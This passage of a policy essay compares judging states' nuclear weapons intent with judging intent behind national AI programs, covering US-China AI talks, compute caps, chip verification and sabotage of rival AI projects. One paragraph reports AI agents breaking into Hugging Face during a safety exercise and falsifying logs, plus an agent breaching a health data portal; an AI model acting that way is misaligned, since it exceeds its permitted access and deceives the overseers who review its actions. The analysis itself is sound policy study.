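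Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early mistakes. He doubts that the Corona spy satellites, introduced in 1959, explain it, because Corona concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved most for American allies. The improvement also came before President Kennedy gave the subject more attention. A 1974 estimate that Miller checked separately was 89 percent correct, so the gain seems to have lasted.

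The scholars were also measuring different things. In July 1965 British intelligence judged that India could test a device within twelve to eighteen months of deciding to. That October it repeated the timescale and added that, as far as it knew, India had not decided. Bollfrass considers the timescale too short, so the estimate exaggerated India's capability, but it was right about India's intent. Someone who only counted how many of the forecast nuclear powers had appeared by 1970 might call it another false alarm.

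An agency could also score well on accuracy by always predicting restraint, since most countries never build a bomb. That doesn't explain the American record in the 1960s, when predictions of proliferation were almost as accurate as predictions of restraint. These figures count against Levite's 2019 argument that agencies regularly saw intent to get weapons where there was little or none. His claim fits 1957 and 1958 much better than the years that followed.

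However, Levite also argued that scholars used intelligence estimates to decide which states had wanted the bomb. If Miller's data set relied on such reporting, it would agree with the estimates partly for that reason. Miller repeated the exercise with another scholar's classification and got about 75 percent, so the result does not depend on a single list. But both lists divide states into those that pursued weapons and those that did not, so neither has a category for states that had not decided.

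### Scoring an estimate of an undecided state

Even when a government has made up its mind, it can be impossible to call a single forecast right or wrong. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of victory and then loses. He may have misjudged the battle or been unlucky. The usual remedy is to pool many 70 percent forecasts and check whether the generals won about 70 percent of the time. This works because everyone can agree on who won each battle.

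It is much harder to agree on what India had decided. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American agencies gave a better than even chance that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons "within the next few years". According to Bollfrass, India then took the following path:

- 1964: it began a project on peaceful nuclear explosives and closed it the same year
- 1967: by the second half of the year it was committed to a course that led toward weapons, and scientists later got permission for theoretical work on explosive designs
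- 1972: it formally restarted work on a device
- 1974: it exploded one, then did not turn it into a deliverable weapon
- 1980: it seems to have committed itself to explosives that were not for peaceful use
- 1989: it decided to build an arsenal, and it could probably deliver weapons by about 1990

The Americans were right within a few years if developing weapons includes design work, but about twenty years too early if it means deciding to have an arsenal. Bollfrass marks a similar CIA judgment from December 1964 as correct, but someone with a stricter definition could fairly mark it wrong. In 1969 the British predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. India's nuclear explosion came five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but no help to an official who wanted a warning.

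The scoring rules can also exclude the most honest estimates. Miller left out 54 assessments, about 21 percent of the total, because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" that he could not score. Analysts sometimes use these words to avoid blame, but they would also use them to describe a government that hadn't decided. In 1971 the British Foreign Office wrote that India had rejected producing nuclear weapons but had kept the option of developing the capability, and so had reserved the right to conduct peaceful explosions. Bollfrass considers this close to what India later did. A scorer who had to choose between "will build" and "won't build" would have trouble giving the British any credit.

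American satellites could photograph India's plants but could not resolve this uncertainty. Miller quotes the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, who calls India's eventual choice "a question that no one, not even the Indian government itself, could answer".

The agencies' good overall record is therefore fair evidence that they can tell which states are interested in a bomb and roughly how far those states have got. It is much weaker evidence that they can tell a state secretly building a bomb from an undecided hedger, because few of the tests required that distinction.

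### What a refusal reveals

Analysts have often inferred a state's intentions from the restrictions it refuses. This worked fairly well in India's case. Its leaders said they rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it was discriminatory, but foreign analysts rightly took the refusal as a sign that India might one day want weapons, although they could not tell from it when.

Argentina stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, held back from the regional treaty against nuclear weapons and played its suppliers against each other to keep inspections to a minimum. In 1984 the CIA wrote a memorandum on Argentina's reasons. A former Argentine official later said that his country wanted a better nuclear image but was unwilling to accept full inspections in return. Bollfrass judges that Argentina probably never intended to build a bomb.

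A state's acceptance of restrictions could also mislead analysts. India had accepted conditions on its imported reactors, and American, British and German analysts assumed it would keep to them. But India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. India had said openly that it thought a peaceful explosion would break no agreement. British analysts had judged that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but they deleted this from the version of their assessment that they sent to their closest allies.

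Members of the US Congress faced a similar question about Saudi Arabia in September 2026. The Trump administration had signed an agreement in July to help the kingdom build a civil nuclear industry. Classified documents sent to Congress included an assessment that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized in UNN's *U.S. intelligence assesses that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out developing nuclear* (2026). Senator Jeff Merkley argued that if the Saudis had abandoned any intention of developing them, they would have given up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted extensive inspections.

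In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted roughly the limits Merkley describes, while the Saudis refused both to give up enrichment and to sign the Additional Protocol, according to Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. The contrast is some evidence that the Saudis want to keep a weapons option. But Merkley's argument assumes that a state without weapons aims would always give up enrichment. Japan is a counterexample, since it enriches and reprocesses, with American consent since 1988, although its governments have repeatedly decided against a bomb. Argentina wouldn't have passed Merkley's test either. A refusal is at most evidence of hedging, not of a decision to build.

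The intelligence assessment was more cautious than Merkley's argument, since "has not ruled out" does not imply a decision. It also gave Congress little information beyond what Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said in 2018, when he promised that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The State Department, which had helped prepare the documents, was reportedly more confident in the agreement's protections and in Saudi assurances.

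Congress could learn more from the terms of the agreement. Saudi Arabia would at first import enriched uranium while the two governments spent two years studying whether to enrich it in the kingdom. If they agreed to, American companies and their suppliers would build a plant limited to 5 percent enrichment. The limit could rise to 20 percent after another study and a written agreement. American companies would control the plant and not share the technology, which would make the plant less useful to a government that wanted a weapons option, unless the government seized it. Engineers can study whether the government could run the plant without the Americans, even if they don't know what the crown prince intends.

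### What would make this state decide?

When a state's leaders may not have decided whether to build a weapon, outsiders can ask three other questions: what would make them decide to build, how long would it then take, and what would show that they had decided? Analysts can work on these questions whether or not the leaders have decided, and a government can use the answers to plan.

A sensible starting point is how often states that consider nuclear weapons acquire them. Levite and Dalton list twenty-six states, outside the five recognized nuclear powers, that explored or acquired weapons through their own efforts. Five of the twenty-six, about one in five, acquired them.

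That rate is only a rough guide. The twenty-one include countries as different as Norway and Iraq, and force helped to stop Iraq and, so far, Iran. The rate also doesn't measure how likely a state is to decide in any given year. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow 2024) gives reasons to suspect that the causes of proliferation have changed during the nuclear age, for example that nuclear technology is easier to get.

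In December 1973 British intelligence thought India was unlikely to decide to develop nuclear weapons unless China seemed to be planning a full-scale attack or Pakistan took practical steps toward a bomb. Pakistan did take those steps, and by one account its weapons, acquired with Chinese help, were the main reason India finally decided to build an arsenal, sixteen years after the British assessment. But India exploded a nuclear device only five months after the assessment, when neither trigger had occurred. The British had recognized that India might develop a peaceful explosive, but Bollfrass argues that Western analysts missed the preparations because they were so focused on China.

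Analysts should therefore look for triggers inside a country as well as threats from outside. Levite and Dalton describe four pressures on a state near the threshold, one of which is cost. Nuclear material keeps well, but plants decay and experts retire, so leaders who do nothing slowly lose the option. They may respond by giving it up or by crossing the threshold. Levite and Dalton suggest that North Korea under Kim Jong Il, and Pakistan in 1998, saw little saving in staying at the threshold, while South Korea's leaders in the 1970s judged that a bomb option brought more risk than benefit.

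Expectations within the program are another pressure. Engineers who have nearly built a bomb may push to finish it, and officials who have gained influence from the program may want to keep that influence. Levite and Dalton think this may partly explain why India tested weapons in 1998, after roughly two decades near the threshold.

The other two pressures are escalation and misreading. Sanctions or sabotage can persuade some officials to stop and others to hurry, and foreign governments that overestimate a program may attack it. For each of these pressures, analysts can ask which officials would gain influence if it increased and whether those officials favor a bomb.

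Agencies should be able to say how fast a state could build a weapon, because that depends mostly on capability. But the time needed changes as a program develops. India took about two years from restarting work on a device in 1972 to exploding it. By 1989 it had much more experience and could probably deliver a weapon about a year after deciding to build an arsenal.

India's 1974 nuclear test also shows how an agency can miss the signs of a decision. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and a longer warning of a full-scale underground one. It conceded that India could stage a simple demonstration at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time. No warning came in 1974. An American review found that a few reports had pointed to India's intentions, but analysts paid them little attention and the people collecting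 intelligence each assumed that someone else was responsible. Agreeing in advance which signs mattered and who must look for them would have addressed that failure, though it would not have guaranteed a warning.

Seemingly clear evidence of intent can mislead. In 1985 a West German intelligence document cited an unconfirmed report that India's defense ministry, after consulting Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and senior cabinet officials, had told the country's nuclear scientists to continue work on a thermonuclear weapon and be ready to test within two months of a Pakistani test. This looked like a conditional plan. The scientists certainly wanted to be ready, but the document described their aims better than Gandhi's. Bollfrass writes that Gandhi personally opposed nuclear weapons and was probably using a review committee to hold off those who wanted them.

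For Saudi Arabia, the questions have fairly specific answers. The crown prince has named an Iranian bomb as a trigger, and losing American protection is another obvious candidate. Without an enrichment plant of its own, the kingdom would probably need years to make the material for a weapon. Warning signs would include pressure to replace the American operators, a purchase of centrifuges from another supplier, or work on explosives suited to a nuclear device. Congress could discuss this without settling whether the crown prince's 2018 promise was a plan or a bluff.

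Nobody can score a prediction of what a state would do after an event that never happens, but historians can still check the reasoning behind it. Miller compared American estimates of West Germany in the 1960s with later histories and found the analysts mostly right for the right reasons. They expected that doubts about American protection would make West Germany consider nuclear weapons, and that domestic opposition and fear of the Soviet reaction would hold it back. They gave too much weight to treaty limits, and in the earlier estimates they did not mention the American government's own opposition.

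### What mistakes cost, and what guarantees do

Bollfrass observes that overestimating a program can lead to an unnecessary confrontation, while underestimating one can end in the sudden discovery that a country has the bomb. The danger is somewhat different with an undecided state, because foreign governments may change what its leaders decide.

| Outsiders' approach to an undecided state | What they are likely to do | What can go wrong | Example |
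|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a builder | Impose sanctions, sabotage plants or bomb them | Leaders who wanted to wait lose the argument, and the program goes into hiding | Iran since June 2025, where the outcome is still open |
| Treat it as harmless | Supply technology and watch less closely | The state moves ahead without warning, or does more to get noticed | India before May 1974 |
| Give it a reason to keep waiting | Promise protection and press it to hold back | The promise loses credibility and the question returns | South Korea, repeatedly since the 1970s |

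Outsiders have most often given states a reason to wait by promising to defend them. Levite and Dalton think American guarantees, sometimes combined with threats, persuaded several countries to stop short of the threshold, including NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and, to a lesser extent, Taiwan and Sweden. They think the Soviet Union played a similar role in Eastern Europe. By that description, eleven of the twenty-one states that explored weapons and don't have them received some protection from a superpower. The other ten, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Switzerland, had none of the commitments that Levite and Dalton mention.

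A guarantee is therefore not necessary for restraint, and it is not always sufficient, since Britain and France built nuclear weapons as members of NATO. The effect of a promise is also hard to separate from the effect of the pressure that comes with it. The United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea if Park kept his program, and historians still disagree about why he stopped. Nobody can say whether a firm guarantee would have restrained India. American and British officials considered offering one in the 1960s but never produced one that satisfied the Indians.

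The best argument for security guarantees is that they make it easier for undecided leaders to keep putting off a decision on nuclear weapons. That effect lasts only as long as the leaders believe the promise. Other governments will have noticed that Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for much weaker assurances, and that Russia invaded it twenty years later.

Some American allies in Europe are already reconsidering their position on nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the country's nuclear energy law. The Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, has said that Poland should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". Either country might want to host an ally's weapons, join a European deterrent or have the option of building its own, and its leaders may not yet have chosen among these.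 An analyst would have little evidence for judging whether Poland intends to build a bomb. Neither country has an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so either would need years to make its own material, and analysts could watch for an order for such a plant soon after an American withdrawal.

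## Judging the intent behind states' AI programs

An analyst assessing whether Poland wants a nuclear weapon knows what such a weapon is and that Poland has promised not to make one. But no treaty limits how capable an AI system a state may build, and officials who say that a rival government "intends to race" in AI could be accusing it of several different things.

Judging the intent behind a state's AI program might mean judging whether the state plans to break a limit it has accepted. No such limit exists, so suppose that governments agreed to cap training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, at 10²⁷ operations per model. A government could honor the cap, break it in secret, or stay under it while keeping the chips and engineers it would need to exceed it. The last option would be hedging, which would not violate the cap.

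They might instead mean that it plans to dominate other states through superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They fear that a state with sole control of such a system could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would cancel even its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

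An intent to dominate through AI is harder to identify than a plan to break a cap. Every government wants its companies to be ahead, and there is no agreed point at which that becomes a bid for dominance. Leaders also can't plan around superintelligence unless they believe it is coming. After 1945 everyone knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, but many people who run governments and laboratories still doubt that superintelligence is near.

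### What China's leaders want from AI

Many Americans believe that China's leadership is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

Some Chinese documents support this belief. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. An American reader could therefore see the instruction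 as part of a race for AGI or as routine industrial policy.

Chinese companies have been clearer about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of his company in February 2025.

Other evidence suggests that China aims to spread AI through the economy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications. That August the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set a target for adoption of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI or to gain a decisive advantage from it.

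The adoption targets are decent evidence for his view, because a government that expected one breakthrough to settle the contest would have less reason to measure its progress by how many people use AI agents. But it might publish the same targets as cover, or because it wanted both wide adoption and a breakthrough. Xi also told the Politburo in April 2025 to concentrate resources on advanced chips, which China needs for either goal.

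Spreading AI could also be a way of reaching AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a plan to put AI into factories, public services and policing across Wuhan. They argued that systems learning from this real-world data could become more general. If they are right, evidence that China is spreading AI can't show that it isn't pursuing AGI.

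China's purchases of chips are just as ambiguous. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could be a sign that China isn't rushing to train the most capable model, since a government in a rush would presumably buy every good chip it could get. But Bessent attributed the few orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which would suit a government preparing for a long race. He also had an interest in suggesting that American controls were working.

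Evidence of how Beijing distributes its scarce chips would be more useful. If the government took chips from companies and gave them to one secret laboratory, that would resemble the order, budget and responsible organization that mark a decision to build a nuclear weapon. Without such evidence, the public record shows leaders who want China to lead in AI and want it used everywhere, and companies that want AGI. It doesn't show that the leaders have chosen or rejected AGI as a national goal.

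Chinese leaders' calculation could change quickly. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that China was behind the United States but close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Leaders in that position have some reason to see whether AGI looks achievable before staking the economy on it.

### The American government under the same test

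A Chinese analyst using these methods could make a stronger case against the United States. In July 2025 the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the country was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. An official commission has called for a new Manhattan Project. OpenAI has published a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, a central part of the work. In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

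Trump's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including products that already exist. An analyst in Beijing who searched American speeches for the term would find it often and might mistake the president's change of terminology for a new government goal.

Most of the Action Plan concerns things like faster permits for data centers, wider use of AI and exports of American technology. The commission can only advise, and Congress is not known to have funded its project. The companies have chosen the most ambitious goals themselves, partly with investors in mind, and the government has mostly let them proceed.

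The administration is also divided on how much pressure to put on China. Bessent voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played it down. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to ban superintelligence.

It's therefore possible that neither government has decided to seek dominance through superintelligence, even though each can assemble evidence suggesting that the other has. The American case about China relies on an ambiguous phrase and on secrecy, while a Chinese case about the United States would rely on slogans and companies' plans. Neither case includes a known government order to seek dominance.

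### What the dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington that month, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

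The US and Chinese governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. The US government counted November's talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, while Beijing called them the next round.

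The White House did not say when the incident channel would open. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

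Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided the possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. An affected government may not know which kind it is facing. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something like this happened to a Chinese ministry, officials there could reasonably suspect an American operation. A call through the channel might be the quickest way to correct them, but only if they believed the caller.

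Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, what human involvement would be enough or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

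Xi publicly called for the two countries to cooperate so that AI always remains under human control, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported from Chinese state media. In 2024 he had agreed with President Biden that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. These commitments concern how leaders would use AI, so they are weak evidence of how capable a system either side means to build.

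In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Taiwan's *United Daily News* (2026) reported that the next AI session would take place on November 27, but neither government is known to have published a result. So far the dialogue has produced a spoken understanding about military decisions and an incident channel that still lacks rules.

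### Why sabotage depends on reading intent

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a world in which misreading another state's AI program could start a conflict. They argue that rival powers will not let any state gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because that state would threaten them whether it controlled the system or lost control of it. They expect rivals to disable a dangerous project before it finishes. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

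A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, strike the building with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the quiet methods to Stuxnet, the computer worm that targeted Iran's enrichment program.

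In their account, a state can expect an attack if "any" rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". An attack therefore depends on what rivals believe, and the most nervous rival sets the standard. A government could be sabotaged even if it has not made a bid for dominance.

One reply is that intent hardly matters, since a system that escapes its builders' control is dangerous whatever they wanted. This resembles the argument for putting capability before intent in nuclear policy, and it has some merit. But a threat can deter a government only if the government knows what to avoid. If rivals would also sabotage ordinary commercial progress, a government gains little from restraint.

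Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem. They want rivals to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, and to spare data centers that run consumer services. They suggest inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. An AI system might do the inspecting and report only whether a facility was creating a destabilizing model, without revealing trade secrets.

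It should be fairly easy to tell a data center that answers customers' questions from one that trains a new model. The difficult case is a company that trains a new model both to sell and to speed up its own research. Hendrycks and colleagues regard "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve their successors, as a main route to strategic monopoly. OpenAI's automated researcher would be a step in that direction, but it is also a commercial goal that the company announced openly and that no government is known to have ordered. A Chinese official who accepted Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning might have grounds to sabotage it, even if the American government had no plan to dominate anyone.

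Sabotage could also make intentions harder to read. Training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage, so a laboratory whose model turned out badly by chance might blame a foreign government. A government that feared sabotage might bury its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building above ground, and they warn that rumors of the construction could alarm rivals. A buried data center would look like strong evidence of a bid for dominance, since no ordinary business would pay for it, but a government might build one only to protect what it already had.

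The attacks on Iran are a reason to worry that sabotage might lead an undecided government to take over its companies' AI research and hide it. That would turn a commercial race into the state project the attackers feared.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly compare AI to nuclear weapons and liken AI chips to uranium. The idea that governments may be undecided about AI, as some have been about the bomb, is an inference from the nuclear cases and not part of their proposal. It depends on how alike the two technologies are.

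In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She lists the main objections to doing so: AI is a general-purpose technology, outsiders find it hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will develop. She argues that comparisons can still be useful, partly because finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson.

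Commercial work can bring a company close to dangerous AI, much as civil nuclear work can bring a state close to a bomb. The most measurable sign of nuclear weapons intent is a surplus of fuel, because reactors need a known amount. This sign has no good counterpart in AI, because nobody can calculate how many AI chips a country needs. A company can always claim that it expects more customers, and it may be right.

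In nuclear programs, analysts look for a secret order from a head of state. AI companies announce their aims, hire for them and sometimes give a date. Outsiders therefore know more about what the builders want than they usually did with nuclear programs, but less about what the government wants, because it may never have considered what it wants from AI. Japan is the closest nuclear parallel, since its power companies own most of its plutonium. Company announcements are also partly advertising. OpenAI might miss its date, and a laboratory that says less might reach the same aim first.

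A bomb cannot be built without a certain amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. Few companies can make the best ones, and most of those chips sit in large data centers, so governments can count them fairly well. But chips aren't used up, and they mostly do harmless work. A state can also rent them abroad, which is why the American restrictions now cover foreign data centers. Most importantly, a finished model can be copied, and someone who steals it needs only enough chips to run it, not the chips that trained it.

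The most serious difference between nuclear and AI programs for judging intent is that an AI developer can create a weapon without deciding to. No country has ever acquired a nuclear bomb without somebody deciding to build one, so an undecided hedger remains without a bomb until its leaders choose otherwise. An AI developer can train a model for general use and then discover that it is very good at breaking into computers. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. Even an accurate report that a government had no intention of building a cyberweapon might reassure nobody, because the government could have one by accident.

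These differences make undecided governments more likely in AI, because a state can become highly capable without its leaders ever facing a choice. But they also make indecision less reassuring. Someone who accepts all the arguments for patience with a nuclear hedger could still reasonably want stricter limits on an undecided AI power.

### A limit that a month of computing could break

Outsiders might get little warning under the hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a company has a million chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second but average 40 percent of that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they do 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so they would reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

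| Chips working on the model | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | About 29 days |
| 500,000 | About 58 days |
| 100,000 | About 289 days |

Twenty-nine days is much shorter than a nuclear threshold state's three to six months, but it is more comparable to breakout time, which for Iran had fallen to about a week by 2025. Both figures are for machines that are already running. Like a stock of enriched uranium, a finished model needs further work before anyone can use it as a weapon, though perhaps not much if it only has to write code.

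The chips, the building and the electricity supply could be the same for a permitted run and a forbidden one. A company that had reached the cap could exceed it by 10 percent by running its machines for three more days. A cabinet might order this, but a manager might also do it to get better results, or an engineer might do it by miscounting. Outsiders who waited for a sign that the state had decided to break the agreement could easily miss the violation, since the state might never have made that decision.

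The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods let developers get the same results with a third of the computation, a model that once needed 10²⁷ operations would need about 3.3 × 10²⁶. The same million chips could train it in under ten days, within the cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and agree each time on how much methods had improved.

### Acting without knowing

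If intent is this hard to establish, governments can first try to limit acts they can observe, for example by capping training compute. They could also set a duty that developers must meet before releasing a system. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, proposed this as the next subject for the US-China dialogue. Both governments could check whether a company had run an agreed test, whatever its leaders intended.

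Checking a cap would be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building a device into AI chips that can prove what calculations the chips have done. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centers, and national intelligence agencies would look for cheating, as they do now with nuclear technology.

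They suggest testing one finished chip in a thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them, and if it had tampered with 3,000, the chance would be about 95 percent. A secret training run like those in the table would need far more chips than that, so this check would probably catch it, provided that the chips passed through inspected factories and the tests recognized tampering. The check would be of little use against a thief, since Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model from the system might require compromising only one device.

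Any such agreement also needs political support, which it now lacks. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who compare AI proposals with the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that states will see similar AI proposals the same way. Beijing would probably react like this to a cap set at the level American companies had just reached.

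Governments could also declare in advance what would make them act. Hendrycks and colleagues want the AI powers to spell out their steps of escalation, from spying to open attack, so that nobody mistakes one for another. Spelling out what would trigger those steps would help at least as much. "We will respond if you train a model above this size without inspectors" gives a rival something it can avoid, while "we will respond if you seek dominance" requires the rival to guess how its behavior looks. The drawback is that a clear line leaves a rival free to do anything just short of it. A government that announces a line and then does nothing, as Israel did for years after naming 20 percent enrichment in Iran, also makes its next warning less believable.

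Governments could more easily offer reassurance. They could invite foreign observers to tests of their companies' models, warn each other about accidents, or publicly promise not to build a secret state project. Some of these steps would be harder for a government planning such a project than for an honest one, which makes them informative. But a promise made now is weak evidence of what a government will do next year, and in AI the systems it would need to break that promise may already be running. The United States is also sending mixed signals by offering China talks on safety while officials say that American laboratories must stay ahead.

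Finally, intelligence agencies could include "undecided" as a possible finding in their reports to governments. They would separate a government's orders from its companies' aims and describe what might change the leaders' minds. The table shows what such a report might contain, using only public evidence. The last two rows are inferences, and classified sources might contradict any row.

| Question | China | United States |
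|---|---|---|
| Has the government ordered superintelligence? | No known order | No known order |
| What do leading companies want? | AGI, at DeepSeek and Alibaba | An automated AI researcher by March 2028, at OpenAI |
| What might make leaders decide? | Signs that an American system was improving itself; a complete loss of foreign chips | Signs that China had caught up; a major attack using Chinese AI |
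| What would show a decision? | The state moving scarce chips to one closed project | Congress funding a national project; the government taking over a laboratory |

This format also has weaknesses. "Undecided" is a safe answer for analysts who don't want to be wrong, so they should state what evidence would have led to a different finding. The finding can also go out of date within weeks, because a government that had decided nothing in March could have a model above the cap in April. An agency would need to keep watching the data centers even after concluding that nobody had ordered anything, and its government would need to decide beforehand how to respond if the cap were broken by mistake.
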